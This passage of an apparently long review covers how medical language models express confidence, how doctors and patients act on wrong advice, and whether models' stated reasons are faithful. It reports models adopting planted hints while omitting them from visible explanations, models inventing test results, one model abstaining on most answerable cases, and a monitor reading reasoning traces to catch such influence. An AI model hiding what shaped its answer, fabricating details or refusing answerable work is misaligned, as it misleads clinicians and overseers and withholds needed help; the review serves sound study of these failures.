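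This is encouraging for stated confidence, but each correlation is based on six points, one for each amount of information. A high correlation also doesn't show that stated confidence matched accuracy. If confidence rose from 85% to 95% while accuracy rose from 10% to 60%, the correlation could still be near 1.

They then designed a method that looks for missing information. The model proposes a diagnosis, retrieves a list of its typical symptoms, and marks each one as supported, missing or contradicted by what the patient said. In their example, a patient has stomach pain, nausea and a slight fever, and the model diagnoses appendicitis with a confidence of 30 out of 100 because several important signs are missing. The method did better than existing methods in their tests. However, it checks the evidence for the proposed diagnosis, so a well-supported diagnosis of tension headache could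 score highly before anyone had asked about signs of bleeding.

The triage test by You and colleagues shows how hard it is to get models to ask for more information only when they need it. Asking was the correct action in 37 of the 135 decisions, but the five models, running without step-by-step reasoning, each chose it in only 0 to 10 of those cases. The researchers then asked one of them, a commercial model called Jev that returns probabilities for a fixed list of actions, a separate yes-or-no question about whether it had enough information. Jev flagged 36 of the 37 cases as needing more information, but also flagged more than half of the other 98. Rewording the question changed 15 to 17 of its 135 decisions.

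### Withholding the least certain answers

In selective answering, the developer sets a confidence threshold and the system withholds any answer below it. Suppose a model answers 100 questions: 40 at 95% confidence (38 right), 30 at 85% (24 right) and 30 at 60% (15 right).

| Threshold | Share answered | Accuracy of answers given | Wrong answers given | Right answers withheld |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
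| None | 100% | 77% | 23 | 0 |
| 80% | 70% | 89% | 8 | 15 |
| 90% | 40% | 95% | 2 | 39 |

A developer can choose a confidence threshold by plotting accuracy against the share of questions answered. If the confidence value separates right answers from wrong ones well, accuracy rises as the system answers fewer questions. If the AUROC is 0.5, raising the threshold usually withholds the same share of right and wrong answers, so accuracy stays at roughly 77%.

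*CRS-Triage* (2026) applied the idea to two emergency department datasets. Its main measure was a penalty that weights some triage errors more heavily than others. When the system withheld 20% of cases instead of 10%, the average penalty on the remaining cases fell from 0.291 to 0.208 in one dataset and from 0.328 to 0.247 in the other. With 20% withheld, the system still under-triaged about 5% of the remaining patients.

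When a model withholds an answer because it is unsure, someone else has to handle the case. In a hospital a nurse can do this, but a person using a chatbot at night may have nobody to ask. Even when the model is confident in a triage level, the escalation threshold still has to be applied, because it depends on the remaining chance of an emergency.

### From exam questions to patients

A confidence threshold that works on exam questions can let through too many wrong answers about patients, even if the confidence value separates right answers from wrong ones equally well in both settings. Suppose 80% of right answers and 20% of wrong answers pass the threshold. On an exam where the model gets 85 of 100 questions right, 68 right answers and 3 wrong ones pass, so about 4% of the answers given are wrong. If the model is right about only 50 of 100 patients, 40 right answers and 10 wrong ones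 pass, so 20% of the answers given are wrong.

The confidence value may also be less reliable for patients' questions than for exam questions. Exam questions usually contain all the necessary facts and always include the right option, whereas patients leave things out. When Tahermazandarani and colleagues removed the correct options from their test questions, GPT-5's expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 0.04 to 0.60.

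The same threshold can give different results even on similar sets of cases. You et al. chose thresholds for Jev that kept the rate of unnecessary requests for information to at most 10% on one part of their benchmark. On another part, the rate was 15% to 16%.

Wang and colleagues used a statistical method that guarantees, with a chosen level of certainty, that the error rate among the answers given stays below a limit. With a limit of 15%, their system answered 55% of the MedQA questions on which all eight answers had agreed, and 9.0% of those answers were wrong. But the guarantee holds only if future questions come from the same mix as the ones used to set the threshold. When they combined questions from two exam sets, they could not find a threshold that met any of their limits.

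They recommend that a hospital set the threshold on its own cases and set it again when its mix of patients changes. To do so, the hospital must find out which past answers were right, including those given to patients who never came in.

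## How people act on wrong advice, and what a displayed confidence level changes

A confidence threshold hides answers that score below it. The alternative is to show every answer with its confidence value and let readers decide whether to rely on it. This helps only if it increases readers' doubt about wrong answers more than about right ones.

Suppose a model is right in 80 of 100 cases and a doctor follows 90% of its advice, whether right or wrong. The doctor follows 72 right recommendations and 18 wrong ones. A general warning that AI makes mistakes might lower the 90% to 70% for right and wrong advice alike. The doctor would then follow 14 wrong recommendations instead of 18, but only 56 right ones instead of 72. The loss of good advice matters, since physicians in the Stanford study often left out appropriate actions that the assistant had suggested. A useful display has to lead doctors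 to reject a larger share of the wrong advice than of the right advice.

### Members of the public with a chatbot

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested how well people use a model's advice when no clinician is involved. They recruited 1,298 adults in the UK between August and October 2024 and gave each up to two of ten medical scenarios to act out. In one scenario, a student has a sudden, severe headache at the cinema. Participants chose one of five actions, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and listed the conditions they had considered. Three doctors had agreed on the right action for each scenario, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

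The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly internet search. All three models are now old. Each group gave 600 responses. The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models. The table shows percentages of responses.

| Result | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
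| Model alone named a relevant condition | 94.7 | 99.2 | 90.8 |
| Model named one while talking to a participant | 65.7 | 67.0 | 73.2 |
| Participant's final answer included one | under 34.5 | under 34.5 | under 34.5 |
| Model alone chose the right action | 64.7 | 48.8 | 55.5 |
| Participant chose the right action | under 44.2 | under 44.2 | under 44.2 |

People who used their usual sources chose the right action about as often as people who used a language model, but were better at naming a relevant condition. A little under half of them named one, and their odds of doing so were 1.76 times those of the people who used a model. Participants in every group tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was.

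In 16 of the 30 transcripts that the researchers read closely, the participant's first message left out important details, and more symptoms came up later in only seven of those. The models also gave inconsistent advice. Two participants described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words, but a model correctly advised one to seek emergency care, while the other was advised to lie down in a dark room.

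The larger loss came after the model had mentioned a relevant condition. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, 34.0% of them relevant. Participants listed an average of 1.33 conditions in their final answers, 38.7% of them relevant, so they were only slightly better than chance at picking the good suggestions from the bad. A reliable confidence value beside each suggestion might have helped them choose, but it could not have supplied a symptom that nobody mentioned. Some participants were already looking for signs of confidence in the model's tone, and one explained a decision by saying that "the AI seemed pretty confident".

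The participants were acting, so they felt no pain or fear and could not notice a symptom that the script left out. Newer models may also ask better questions. But high test scores are not good evidence that people will use a model well. Some models scored above 80% on exam questions about a scenario's conditions while fewer than 20% of their users got the scenario right. When Bean and colleagues replaced the participants with simulated patients, these chose the right action 57.3% of the time. The simulated results only weakly predicted which scenarios real people would find hard, which is a reason for caution about the many studies that use a model to play the patient.

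Sumant Ranji, a physician at the University of California, San Francisco, concluded from this trial and the ChatGPT Health test that patients should not currently use public models for diagnosis or triage (*Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM*). The trial supports a milder conclusion, that these three models were no better than a search engine at helping people choose what to do.

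### Physicians who receive wrong advice

Wrong suggestions can mislead even experienced doctors. This is an example of automation bias, which researchers first described in aviation. In one of the clearest medical experiments, described in the review *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with suggested ratings that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figure fell from 79.7% to 19.8%.

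*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, by Ihsan Qazi and colleagues, describes a similar test with a language model. In mid-2025, 44 physicians in Pakistan each diagnosed six invented cases in 75 minutes. All had completed 20 hours of training on language models, including how to evaluate their output critically. They could choose to consult GPT-4o's recommendations, which were unaltered for half of the physicians and contained deliberate errors in three of the six cases for the other half.

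Reviewers who did not know each physician's group scored the answers for the diagnoses considered, the evidence for and against them, and the next steps. Physicians averaged 84.9% with error-free advice and 73.3% with flawed advice. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14.0 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of 8.3 to 19.7 in the preprint. The leading diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases with error-free advice and 76.1% with flawed advice.

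The effect of a single piece of wrong advice was probably larger than 14 points, because half of the cases in the flawed group had sound advice. If the whole loss came from the other half, it was about 28 points per flawed case. About 70% of the physicians in both groups consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician. If only they were affected, they lost around 40 points on flawed cases. These calculations are rough, but they show why an average over mixed cases can understate the danger.

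In a reply, Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu objected that the trial shows the effect of wrong information, not a bias specific to advice from machines. The design supports their objection, because both groups got their advice from ChatGPT and only its correctness differed. To isolate automation bias, the researchers would have needed another group that got the same errors from a human colleague. The mammography experiment has the same problem.

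Studies that varied the supposed source of the advice also support the objection. Gaube and colleagues found that inaccurate advice lowered physicians' accuracy whether it was labelled as coming from an AI system or a radiologist (described in *Sycophancy in Large Language Models in Oral and Maxillofacial Radiology*). A more recent randomised study found that internal medicine faculty adopted advice at nearly the same rate whether they believed it came from AI or a human specialist (*Doctors Trust AI Consultation Advice as Much as Human Advice, Study Finds*, 2026).

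The choice of safeguard depends on why doctors accept bad recommendations. If they trusted machines too much in general, a reminder that machines make mistakes might be enough. If plausible wrong information misleads them whatever its source, they need to know which recommendations to doubt.

### A traffic light beside the recommendation

Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested such a display. In their study, 72 physicians with AI training evaluated six cases and could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendation for each. Three of the six recommendations contained deliberate, clinically significant errors. The control group saw only the recommendations, while the other group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests and a rating of each recommendation, shown as a number and a coloured light.

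The rating was the average confidence of three models from different companies. The trial's registered plan, published on ClinicalTrials.Veeva, names them as GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. It sets the colours as follows:

- red if the average confidence is below ChatGPT's accuracy on the standard tests
- orange if it is above that accuracy but below 100%
- green only if it is 100%, and even then with a standard safety warning

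Physicians with the display scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). This is good evidence that the display helped under these conditions, though the benefit could be anywhere from slight to large. The loss in the first trial was about twice the size of this gain, but the two trials used different models and designs, so they don't show how much of that loss the display would undo.

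The overall score does not separate the flawed recommendations from the sound ones. If it gives all six cases equal weight, a gain of about 15 points on the three flawed cases and no change on the others would produce the result. So would a gain of 20 points on the flawed cases and a loss of 5 on the sound ones, which averages 7.5. Half of the advice in the trial was wrong. If only one recommendation in ten were wrong, the second pattern would lower the average score by 2.5 points (0.1 × 20 − 0.9 × 5 = −2.5). A display that makes doctors more suspicious of all advice can therefore raise the average score in a trial with many errors but lower it in a hospital where errors are rare.

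The score also doesn't show how often the light turned red for the planted errors, and even a perfect record on them might not carry over to ordinary use. The researchers planted these errors on purpose, so GPT-5.1 may well have been able to produce the right answer when it rated them. A model is more likely to rate an error as correct if it made the error itself, and the other two models may make the same error. A trial using errors that the model had made on its own would be a harder test of the light.

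The trial also cannot show which cue helped. The benchmark figure might have reminded physicians that ChatGPT is fallible, or the light might have directed them to particular cases. A coloured light might also help simply by making people pause. Researchers could test these explanations by comparing groups that get only the figure, only the light, both or neither, and adding a group whose lights change colour at random.

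A separate experiment suggests that the benchmark figure contributed little. *Beyond Confidence Scores* (Ning Wang, 2026) describes a study of 272 participants that compared five ways of communicating an AI system's performance. Stating the system's overall accuracy did not improve participants' decisions. But in the physicians' trial, the benchmark figure also set the boundary between red and orange, so it might have helped physicians interpret the light even if it is useless by itself.

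### A wrong answer with a green light

Suppose a 67-year-old man has a bulge in his aorta, the body's main artery, that has begun to leak and could kill him within hours. He arrives with sudden pain in his left side that runs down to his groin, and a urine test finds a trace of blood. The note leaves out that he fainted at home. The model diagnoses a kidney stone and recommends painkillers and a scan next week.

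Three models then rate the recommendation. All of them are given the same note, and the pain and the blood fit a kidney stone, so each reports 100% confidence and the light turns green. The doctor had been considering an immediate ultrasound, because a first kidney stone at 67 is suspicious, but now decides it can wait. The models' agreement could not reveal the fainting, because the note didn't mention it.

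Averaging can also hide a disagreement. The ratings below are invented and assume that ChatGPT's accuracy on the standard tests is 85%.

| GPT-5.1 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Average | Light |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | Green |
| 100% | 100% | 58% | 86% | Orange |
| 95% | 90% | 40% | 75% | Red |

In the second row, one model has low confidence, but the light is the same colour as it would be if all three were 99% confident. The rule also compares confidence in one recommendation with accuracy on a set of test questions, which are different quantities. Since models tend to be overconfident, their confidence in a wrong answer can easily exceed the boundary for red.

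A light like this can still do more good than harm. Suppose the model is right in 80 of 100 cases, and the light is green for 40 of the right answers and 4 of the 20 wrong ones. Suppose also that checking a wrong answer always reveals the error. Without the light, a busy doctor checks a random half of the answers. With the light, the doctor checks 90% of the answers that aren't green and 10% of those that are. The last column shows the results if 12 of the wrong answers are green instead of 4.

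| | No light | 4 wrong answers green | 12 wrong answers green |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Answers checked | 50 | 55 | 48 |
| Errors caught, of 20 | 10 | 15 | 8 |
| Share of green errors missed | – | 90% | 90% |

In the middle column, the light raises the number of errors caught from 10 to about 15 and takes a little more work. But the doctor misses 90% of the errors the light marks green, compared with half of those same errors without the light. With these checking habits, the light does net harm once more than half of the errors are marked green. That could happen on difficult cases, because models can share mistakes, as two OpenAI models did in the triage test by You and colleagues.

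Even in the middle column, 4 of the 44 green answers (about 9%) are wrong. If those wrong answers missed emergencies, the risk would be above the 5% threshold for going to hospital in the earlier example, so a green light would not justify sending a patient home.

One remedy is to show how the system performed on similar past cases. This did help participants in the study Wang describes, especially when the AI was confident and wrong. For the man with the pain in his side, the display might show that the system was right in only 14 of its last 20 diagnoses of a first kidney stone in patients over 60. That record could prompt an ultrasound even if the models reported high confidence. The hospital would have to know the true diagnoses in those 20 cases and choose a sensible definition of "similar", and 20 cases give only a rough estimate.

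Participants in that study made better decisions but did not report understanding the system any better. Developers who judge a display by asking users whether it made the system clearer could therefore reject one that improves decisions.

### One score, or a score for every step

A single confidence score for a whole reply can hide a doubtful sentence among many sound ones. A reply about food poisoning in pregnancy might be right about the usual symptoms but wrong about which cheeses to avoid. More detailed displays mark the uncertainty of each step or word.

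*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) compared three ways of showing a model's uncertainty, in a study of 192 US adults who had degrees but no medical jobs. Each participant answered eight difficult medical questions using prepared answers from GPT-4o-mini, four right and four wrong. They could also open links or search the web. One group saw no uncertainty information. A second saw a bar with one score for the whole answer. A third saw a diagram of the main claim and the arguments for and against it, each with a score. A fourth saw words shaded in red, with darker shading for words to which the model had given a lower probability.

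The table gives the researchers' estimates. The last column is people's confidence in their own final answer, from 1 to 5.

| Display | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers | Own accuracy | Own confidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 82.7% | 51.7% | 65.7% | 4.25 |
| One score | 76.6% | 55.1% | 61.7% | 4.09 |
| Score for each argument | 82.0% | 51.9% | 64.6% | 3.96 |
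| Shaded words | 88.6% | 57.3% | 64.8% | 4.16 |

None of the displays improved accuracy. Shading individual words made people agree with the model more often overall, with no sign that the increase was limited to right answers. Readers may have agreed more because they took the unshaded words as verified, though the experiment did not test this.

More worryingly, the diagram reduced checking. With it, people opened links for 32% of questions, compared with 56% without any display, and searched the web for 25%, compared with 34%. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the diagram may have been clear enough for people to judge the answer without looking elsewhere. If so, people relied on the model's rating of its own answer instead of outside evidence, and their accuracy did not improve. Other additions to an answer can also make people less critical of it. *Large language models improve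 physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) found that physicians were less likely to resist wrong advice when it came with a supporting citation.

With 48 people per group, the experiment could have missed a modest gain or loss in accuracy. The researchers also measured many outcomes, so one of the weaker effects, such as the greater agreement with shaded words, may be due to chance. The displays differed in how they calculated and drew uncertainty, as well as in their level of detail. The confidence scores were often overconfident, and the researchers deliberately kept them that way to reflect current models. Better scores might have produced better decisions.

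### Confidence in words and in probabilities

A chatbot can also express doubt in ordinary language, which needs no display and works in a voice call. The wording appears to matter. Villavicencio and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which "I'm not sure, but..." reduced people's reliance on wrong answers, while an impersonal statement of uncertainty reduced it less. They also cite Metzger and colleagues, who found that a plainly worded disclaimer about a model's limitations could reduce excessive trust.

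Hesitant wording has the same weakness as a numerical confidence level. Unless the wording is more hesitant when the model is wrong, it will put patients off good advice as well as bad. Allaf and Ozcan could not detect any such link between hesitancy and error in their orthodontic test. A permanent disclaimer doesn't help patients tell good advice from bad, because it appears with every answer.

Experiments outside medicine suggest that people may gain little from seeing an AI system's probabilities, even when these contain useful information. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave people visual puzzles and an AI system's answers, 60% of which were right. Some people saw only the answer, while others also saw the system's probability for every option. Those who saw probabilities were right 60.5% of the time, the highest of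 any group, but not significantly more often than those who saw only the answer. On logic questions from a law-school entrance test, people with probabilities scored 47.0% and people with only the answer scored 48.5%. Each group had only 20 people, so the experiments could have missed moderate effects.

The researchers then calculated how accurate the answers in the puzzle experiment would have been if software had used the same probabilities to choose between the person's answer and the system's. The software would accept the system's answer when the most likely option was well ahead of the next one, and otherwise keep the person's. This rule would have been right 69.5% of the time, 9 percentage points more often than the people who saw the probabilities. The researchers calculated this afterwards from those people's answers, so the rule still needs a test with new participants.

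The rule scored higher because it followed the system's right answers more often, 95.0% of the time compared with 75.8%. When the system was wrong, the rule reached the right solution slightly less often, in 31.2% of cases compared with 37.5%. The two kinds of mistake count equally in a puzzle, but in triage, accepting a wrong "stay at home" can do far more harm than ignoring a right one. The people who scored lower could therefore have been the safer choice there.

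## Requiring the model to justify its advice

A confidence value doesn't show the reader what it is based on. Developers can also require the model to give reasons or evidence with its advice, called a model justification. Writing the justification might improve the advice, and even if it doesn't, someone could use it to check the advice.

### Three ways to ask for reasons

Suppose a 58-year-old woman tells a model that her left calf has been swollen and sore for three days, and asks whether she has pulled a muscle. She may have, but a blood clot in the leg can cause the same symptoms.

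The developer can tell the model to explain its reasoning before it answers, a method called chain-of-thought prompting. The explanation then influences the answer. For example, if the model writes that swelling in one leg without an injury can mean a clot, it becomes more likely to warn about clots. But if the model is already likely to suggest a pulled muscle, it may simply write an argument for that diagnosis, and the reasoning then has no effect on its advice.

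An explanation that the model writes after its answer cannot change that answer unless the software lets the model revise it. The explanation may still help a reader notice a mistake.

The developer can also make the model list the evidence it has and the evidence it lacks, then decide whether the evidence justifies an answer. Here, the missing evidence includes whether the woman is short of breath and whether she has had a recent injury, operation or long journey. The list can change the output by leading the model to ask about these things, but the model may also complete the list and still answer "pulled muscle".

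### Explaining before answering

*Why Chain of Thought Fails in Clinical Text Understanding* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2025), the largest test of asking models to reason step by step before answering, found that this lowered the average score of 82 of the 95 models tested. The 87 tasks were based on health records, case reports and online consultations in nine languages. GPT-4o fell from 44.2 to 40.7 points, and weaker models tended to lose more. None of the 13 models that improved gained more than 2.2 points. The losses grew as the reasoning got longer, and reasoning that ended in a wrong answer contained more numbers, units and abbreviations. However, many of the tasks involved extracting or coding information, where reasoning may help less than in giving advice.

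Abouzahir and colleagues tested explanations on their Arabic exam questions and the English translations. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Model | Arabic, answer only | Arabic, explanation first | English, answer only | English, explanation first |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 62.4 | 63.6 | 62.9 | 45.9 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 42.1 | 46.3 | 57.6 | 57.9 |
| Mistral-Small-3.2-24B | 50.3 | 49.5 | 57.8 | 58.0 |
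| Meditron-3-70B | 51.1 | 28.7 | 58.5 | 33.7 |
| Med42-70B | 33.6 | 29.0 | 53.2 | 33.4 |

Scores fell by 17 to 25 points in four of the ten comparisons and changed by less than five in the other six. Part of the loss may come from the limit of 70 tokens, or about 45 English words, on each reply. A model that reached the limit before choosing an option would have got the question wrong. But the researchers also found replies in which the model gave a medically plausible explanation and still chose the wrong option.

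The amount of reasoning a model is allowed clearly affects its accuracy. When Marimuthu and colleagues limited the reasoning in their triage benchmark to two or three sentences, the accuracy of DeepSeek-R1 7B, which its developer trained to reason at length, fell from 50.0% to 29.5%, while that of Mistral 7B rose from 59.0% to 74.4%. A developer therefore has to test the effect on the specific model. The content of the instruction probably matters too. In the German emergency department study, the best set-up led the model through the triage decision step by step, which gave it a procedure to follow that a bare request to explain does not provide.

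### Listing the evidence before answering

In *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting*, Afrasyab (2026) tested whether listing evidence makes models more careful. Four models each answered 300 items under two prompts, which gave 1,200 pairs of answers. Half the items were questions that doctors had asked OpenEvidence, nearly all with clinical details removed or made vaguer. The rest came from HealthBench and a set of diagnostic cases, some without their test results.

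The ordinary prompt asked for an accurate and safe answer. The evidence-sufficiency prompt required a response under four headings: the evidence present, the evidence missing, whether the evidence was sufficient, and the answer. It also told the model to avoid a definite diagnosis or treatment if the information was insufficient.

The main outcome was unsafe overconfidence, which meant giving a definite diagnosis, treatment or plan that the information did not support, without clearly stating doubt or asking for what was missing. The judge, a small model called GPT-5.4-nano, flagged it in 49.3% of answers to the ordinary prompt and 24.7% of answers to the evidence prompt. Switching to the evidence prompt changed the answer from unsafe to safe in 348 pairs and from safe to unsafe in 52.

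Requests for missing information rose from 10.6% to 63.8% of answers, and potentially harmful treatment recommendations fell from 13.2% to 3.3%. But the share of answers that identified the evidence Afrasyab had removed rose only from 8.3% to 19.4%. Although some items had nothing removed, which lowers that share, many of the requests were probably for other details.

### Headings and permission to abstain

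The evidence prompt combined headings with permission to abstain. To separate their effects, Afrasyab tried two more prompts with the same headings on 120 of the items, which gave 480 answers per prompt.

| Prompt | Unsafe overconfidence |
| --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 46.7% |
| Headings alone | 37.7% |
| Headings and an instruction to hold back if evidence is insufficient | 22.9% |
| Headings and an order to commit to a definite answer | 79.8% |

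The headings reduced unsafe overconfidence by 9.0 percentage points, and permission to abstain reduced it by another 14.8. Even with headings alone, the model was asked to state whether the information was sufficient, so the 9.0 points include the effect of that question.

When told to commit to an answer, the models listed what they didn't know and then answered as if they knew it. The judge found potentially harmful treatment in 31.0% of these answers, compared with 10.0% when the prompt had the headings but not this instruction. A hospital form with a required diagnosis box could have the same effect, even if a box for missing evidence comes first.

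### Checking the judge

GPT-5.4-nano was much too strict as a judge. It rated 64.0% of ordinary answers as unsafely overconfident even on cases with full information, where there should have been little room for overconfidence. With Claude Sonnet 5 as a second judge, the reduction was 13.1 points, about half the original estimate. Of the answers both models judged, GPT-5.4-nano alone rated 1,147 as unsafe, while Sonnet alone rated only 15 as unsafe.

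Three physicians then rated samples of the answers without knowing which prompt had produced them or what the judges' verdicts were. In a sample of 120, the majority of physicians rated 6.7% unsafe, while GPT-5.4-nano had flagged 44%. Another sample concentrated on answers that GPT-5.4-nano had labeled unsafe and Sonnet had labeled safe. Two physicians agreed with Sonnet's label on all 46 of these that they could judge. Afrasyab excluded the third physician's ratings of that sample, partly because 79 of the 90 came with almost identical written reasons. In a final sample with more unsafe answers, GPT-5.4-nano flagged all six that the physicians considered unsafe, but also 27 of the 60 safe ones.

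The evidence prompt almost certainly made the models more careful, since both judges agreed on the direction of the change and two rewordings of the prompt had nearly the same effect. But by the physicians' standard, the reduction in unsafe answers can't have been close to 25 percentage points. If each prompt produced half of the 120 answers, the reduction would be only about 13 points even if all the unsafe answers came from the ordinary prompt.

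### The cost in correct diagnoses

To see how this caution affected diagnosis, Afrasyab also compared 330 pairs of answers to cases with complete information and a known diagnosis. Correct diagnoses fell from 80.3% to 50.3%, and abstentions rose from 12.7% to 46.4%. The drop in correct diagnoses varied greatly between models. In the table, the overconfidence columns use GPT-5.4-nano's judgments, and the last column is in percentage points.

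| Model | Unsafe overconfidence, ordinary prompt | Unsafe overconfidence, evidence prompt | Change in correct diagnoses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 58.3% | 15.3% | −7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 46.3% | 27.0% | −2 |
| Grok 4.3 | 12.0% | 5.7% | −10 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 80.7% | 50.7% | −58 |

The overall loss of 30 points mostly reflects Gemini 3.5 Flash. The unweighted average of the four losses is about 19 points, so more than 40% of the pairs must have come from Gemini. The prompt looks worthwhile for GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Gemini abstained on 82% of the cases it had enough information to answer, which would make it nearly useless. A single AI judge scored these diagnoses, and no physician checked its scores.

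Other prompts can make models ask more questions. Managed Healthcare Executive's *Overcoming the overconfidence problem* (2026) describes BODHI, a framework that encourages a model to express doubt and seek context. It raised the share of replies with an appropriate clarifying question from less than 8% to 97% in one model, and from zero to about 74% in another. Its developers have tested it only on vignettes, and real patients may not know the answers or may give up after several questions.

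Neither approach determines how urgently a patient needs care. A prompt for patients should therefore let the model withhold the diagnosis but still require it to advise how soon to seek care.

### Whether the stated reasons matter

A model's stated reason is faithful if it produced the answer. Researchers can test this by removing the reason from the question and asking again. If the answer stays the same, it didn't depend on that reason.

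*Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (Bolla, Deb Purkayastha and Nandi, 2026) tested whether the reasons models give for their answers affect those answers, using six models and 150 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Each model named the clinical concepts behind its answer, and the researchers removed them one at a time. Only 23.3% of the removals changed the answer. In one case, GPT-4o-mini cited a newborn's facial features and heart defect as reasons for its answer. Removing the heart defect changed the answer, but removing the facial features did not.

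The share was lower for correct answers (21.2%) than for incorrect ones (39.8%), which Bolla and colleagues interpret as a sign that models reach correct answers by shortcuts and justify them afterwards. A more innocent explanation is that correct answers usually have more evidence behind them. A doctor with five good reasons for a diagnosis wouldn't abandon it if one disappeared.

Some answers would also have changed without any removal. OpenBioLLM, the least accurate model, changed its answer after 28% of removals, but when it answered an unaltered question ten times, about 27% of its answers differed from its usual one. If the removal test involved similar randomness, it reveals almost nothing about that model's reasons. MedGemma was much more consistent, so its 23% rate of changed answers is better evidence that some of the concepts it cited mattered.

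*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) reports an even lower result from a similar test of stronger models. The researchers had ChatGPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro quote the part of the question that supported each step of their reasoning. Blanking out a quoted passage changed the answer only about 10% of the time. The researchers blanked out one passage at a time, so the objection about multiple reasons applies here too.

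### Changing the question and damaging the reasoning

In *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026) changed clinical details instead of deleting them. They reversed the severity of a condition, turned "reports fever" into "does not report fever", or changed the patient's age or sex. When they replaced "acute" with "chronic" in a question about preventing mountain sickness, Llama-3.1-8B still reasoned about the acute form.

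Across 11 open models, a new detail in the question neither appeared in the reasoning nor changed the answer in 72.9% of cases. Keeping the answer was usually reasonable, since two clinicians found the original answer still defensible in 98.5% of a sample of altered questions. The new detail appeared in the reasoning only 10.5% of the time, which is more worrying, although a good explanation may skip a detail that makes no difference.

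Xu and colleagues therefore also damaged the reasoning itself. They cut it short, deleted or reordered steps, or replaced a decisive word, then had the model continue from there. Accuracy changed by less than two percentage points in 12 of 14 models. The question was still in the prompt, so a model could ignore the damaged reasoning and solve the problem again. Asking nine open models to answer without reasoning made little difference to accuracy in the median case.

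They call such reasoning decorative, meaning it doesn't determine the answer, and distinguish it from reasoning that misdescribes how the model reached the answer. The results come from exam questions and mostly small models, many of which could probably answer without working through the problem. Reasoning may affect the answer more on harder tasks, as the large loss for DeepSeek-R1 7B under a length limit suggests.

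### Reasons that are false

The reasons a model gives can also be false, whether or not they influenced its answer. In Marimuthu and colleagues' benchmark, a 29-year-old man mentioned routine blood tests and said he felt fine. Mistral 7B explained its triage advice by citing a raised result on a clotting test that he had never mentioned.

The AI judge flagged details absent from the patient's message in 69.2% of ChatGPT Health's explanations, the highest rate of the five systems, although ChatGPT Health was the most accurate at triage. The check was strict, and the judge was a small model, Llama 3.1 8B. ChatGPT Health's rate was 48.7% when the prompt contained only symptoms and 89.7% when it also contained test results and examination findings. This increase is odd because a longer prompt gives a model more true details to cite. The judge may have compared the explanations with only the patient's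 own words and counted real test results as invented details.

Limiting Gemma 2 9B's explanations to two or three sentences cut its rate of additions from 56.4% to 25.6% and lowered its triage accuracy by only about four points.

### What someone checking the reasons can see

On this evidence, requiring reasons improves the advice mainly when information is missing and the model is allowed to withhold an answer. When the information is complete, the reasons may only help someone check the answer, which is still useful. A nurse with the patient's record could spot the invented clotting result. Anyone who knows that ketoacidosis is an emergency could see the contradiction when ChatGPT Health named it and advised waiting.

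A model's reasons mislead the person checking its advice when they leave out what influenced the model. Afolabi and colleagues added a line to each exam question stating that a particular wrong option was correct. Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini chose that option 74% to 85% of the time. Claude acknowledged the hint in about half of its explanations, while ChatGPT and Gemini almost never did and gave medical reasons for an answer they had mostly taken from the hint.

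*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that an explanation that omits a hint may be incomplete without being false. This distinction matters for understanding models but is of little help to someone checking the advice, who needs to know about the hint either way.

The reasoning trace, the text that some models write before their visible reply, shows more of the influence of misleading context than the reply does. *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering* (Linzmayer and Elhadad, 2026) tested the effect of adding either fabricated evidence for a wrong option or a bare statement that the option was correct. The bare statement was more persuasive. GPT-5.4 chose the wrong option 49% of the time after the statement and 21% of the time after the fabricated evidence. It did not mention the statement in 87% of its visible replies, and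 it chose the wrong option in 61% of those. The two open models in the study mentioned the misleading text in at least 94% of their reasoning traces, with one exception at 81%. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google withhold the full traces of their leading models.

Linzmayer and Elhadad then had GPT-4.1-mini look for answers influenced by something other than the clinical evidence. They set it to wrongly flag 5% of the answers without such influence. Given a description of typical warning signs, it caught 78% of the influenced answers when it read the reasoning trace of gpt-oss-120b, an open model, but no more than 32% when it read any model's visible replies. The researchers had developed the description on the same data, so both figures may be too high.

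Suppose a hospital checks 1,000 answers in this way and a misleading note has influenced 50 of them. The monitor would catch 39 of the 50 if it read the traces, but only 16 if it read just the visible replies. It would raise about 48 false alarms in either case.

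## What citations and explanations do to the people who read them

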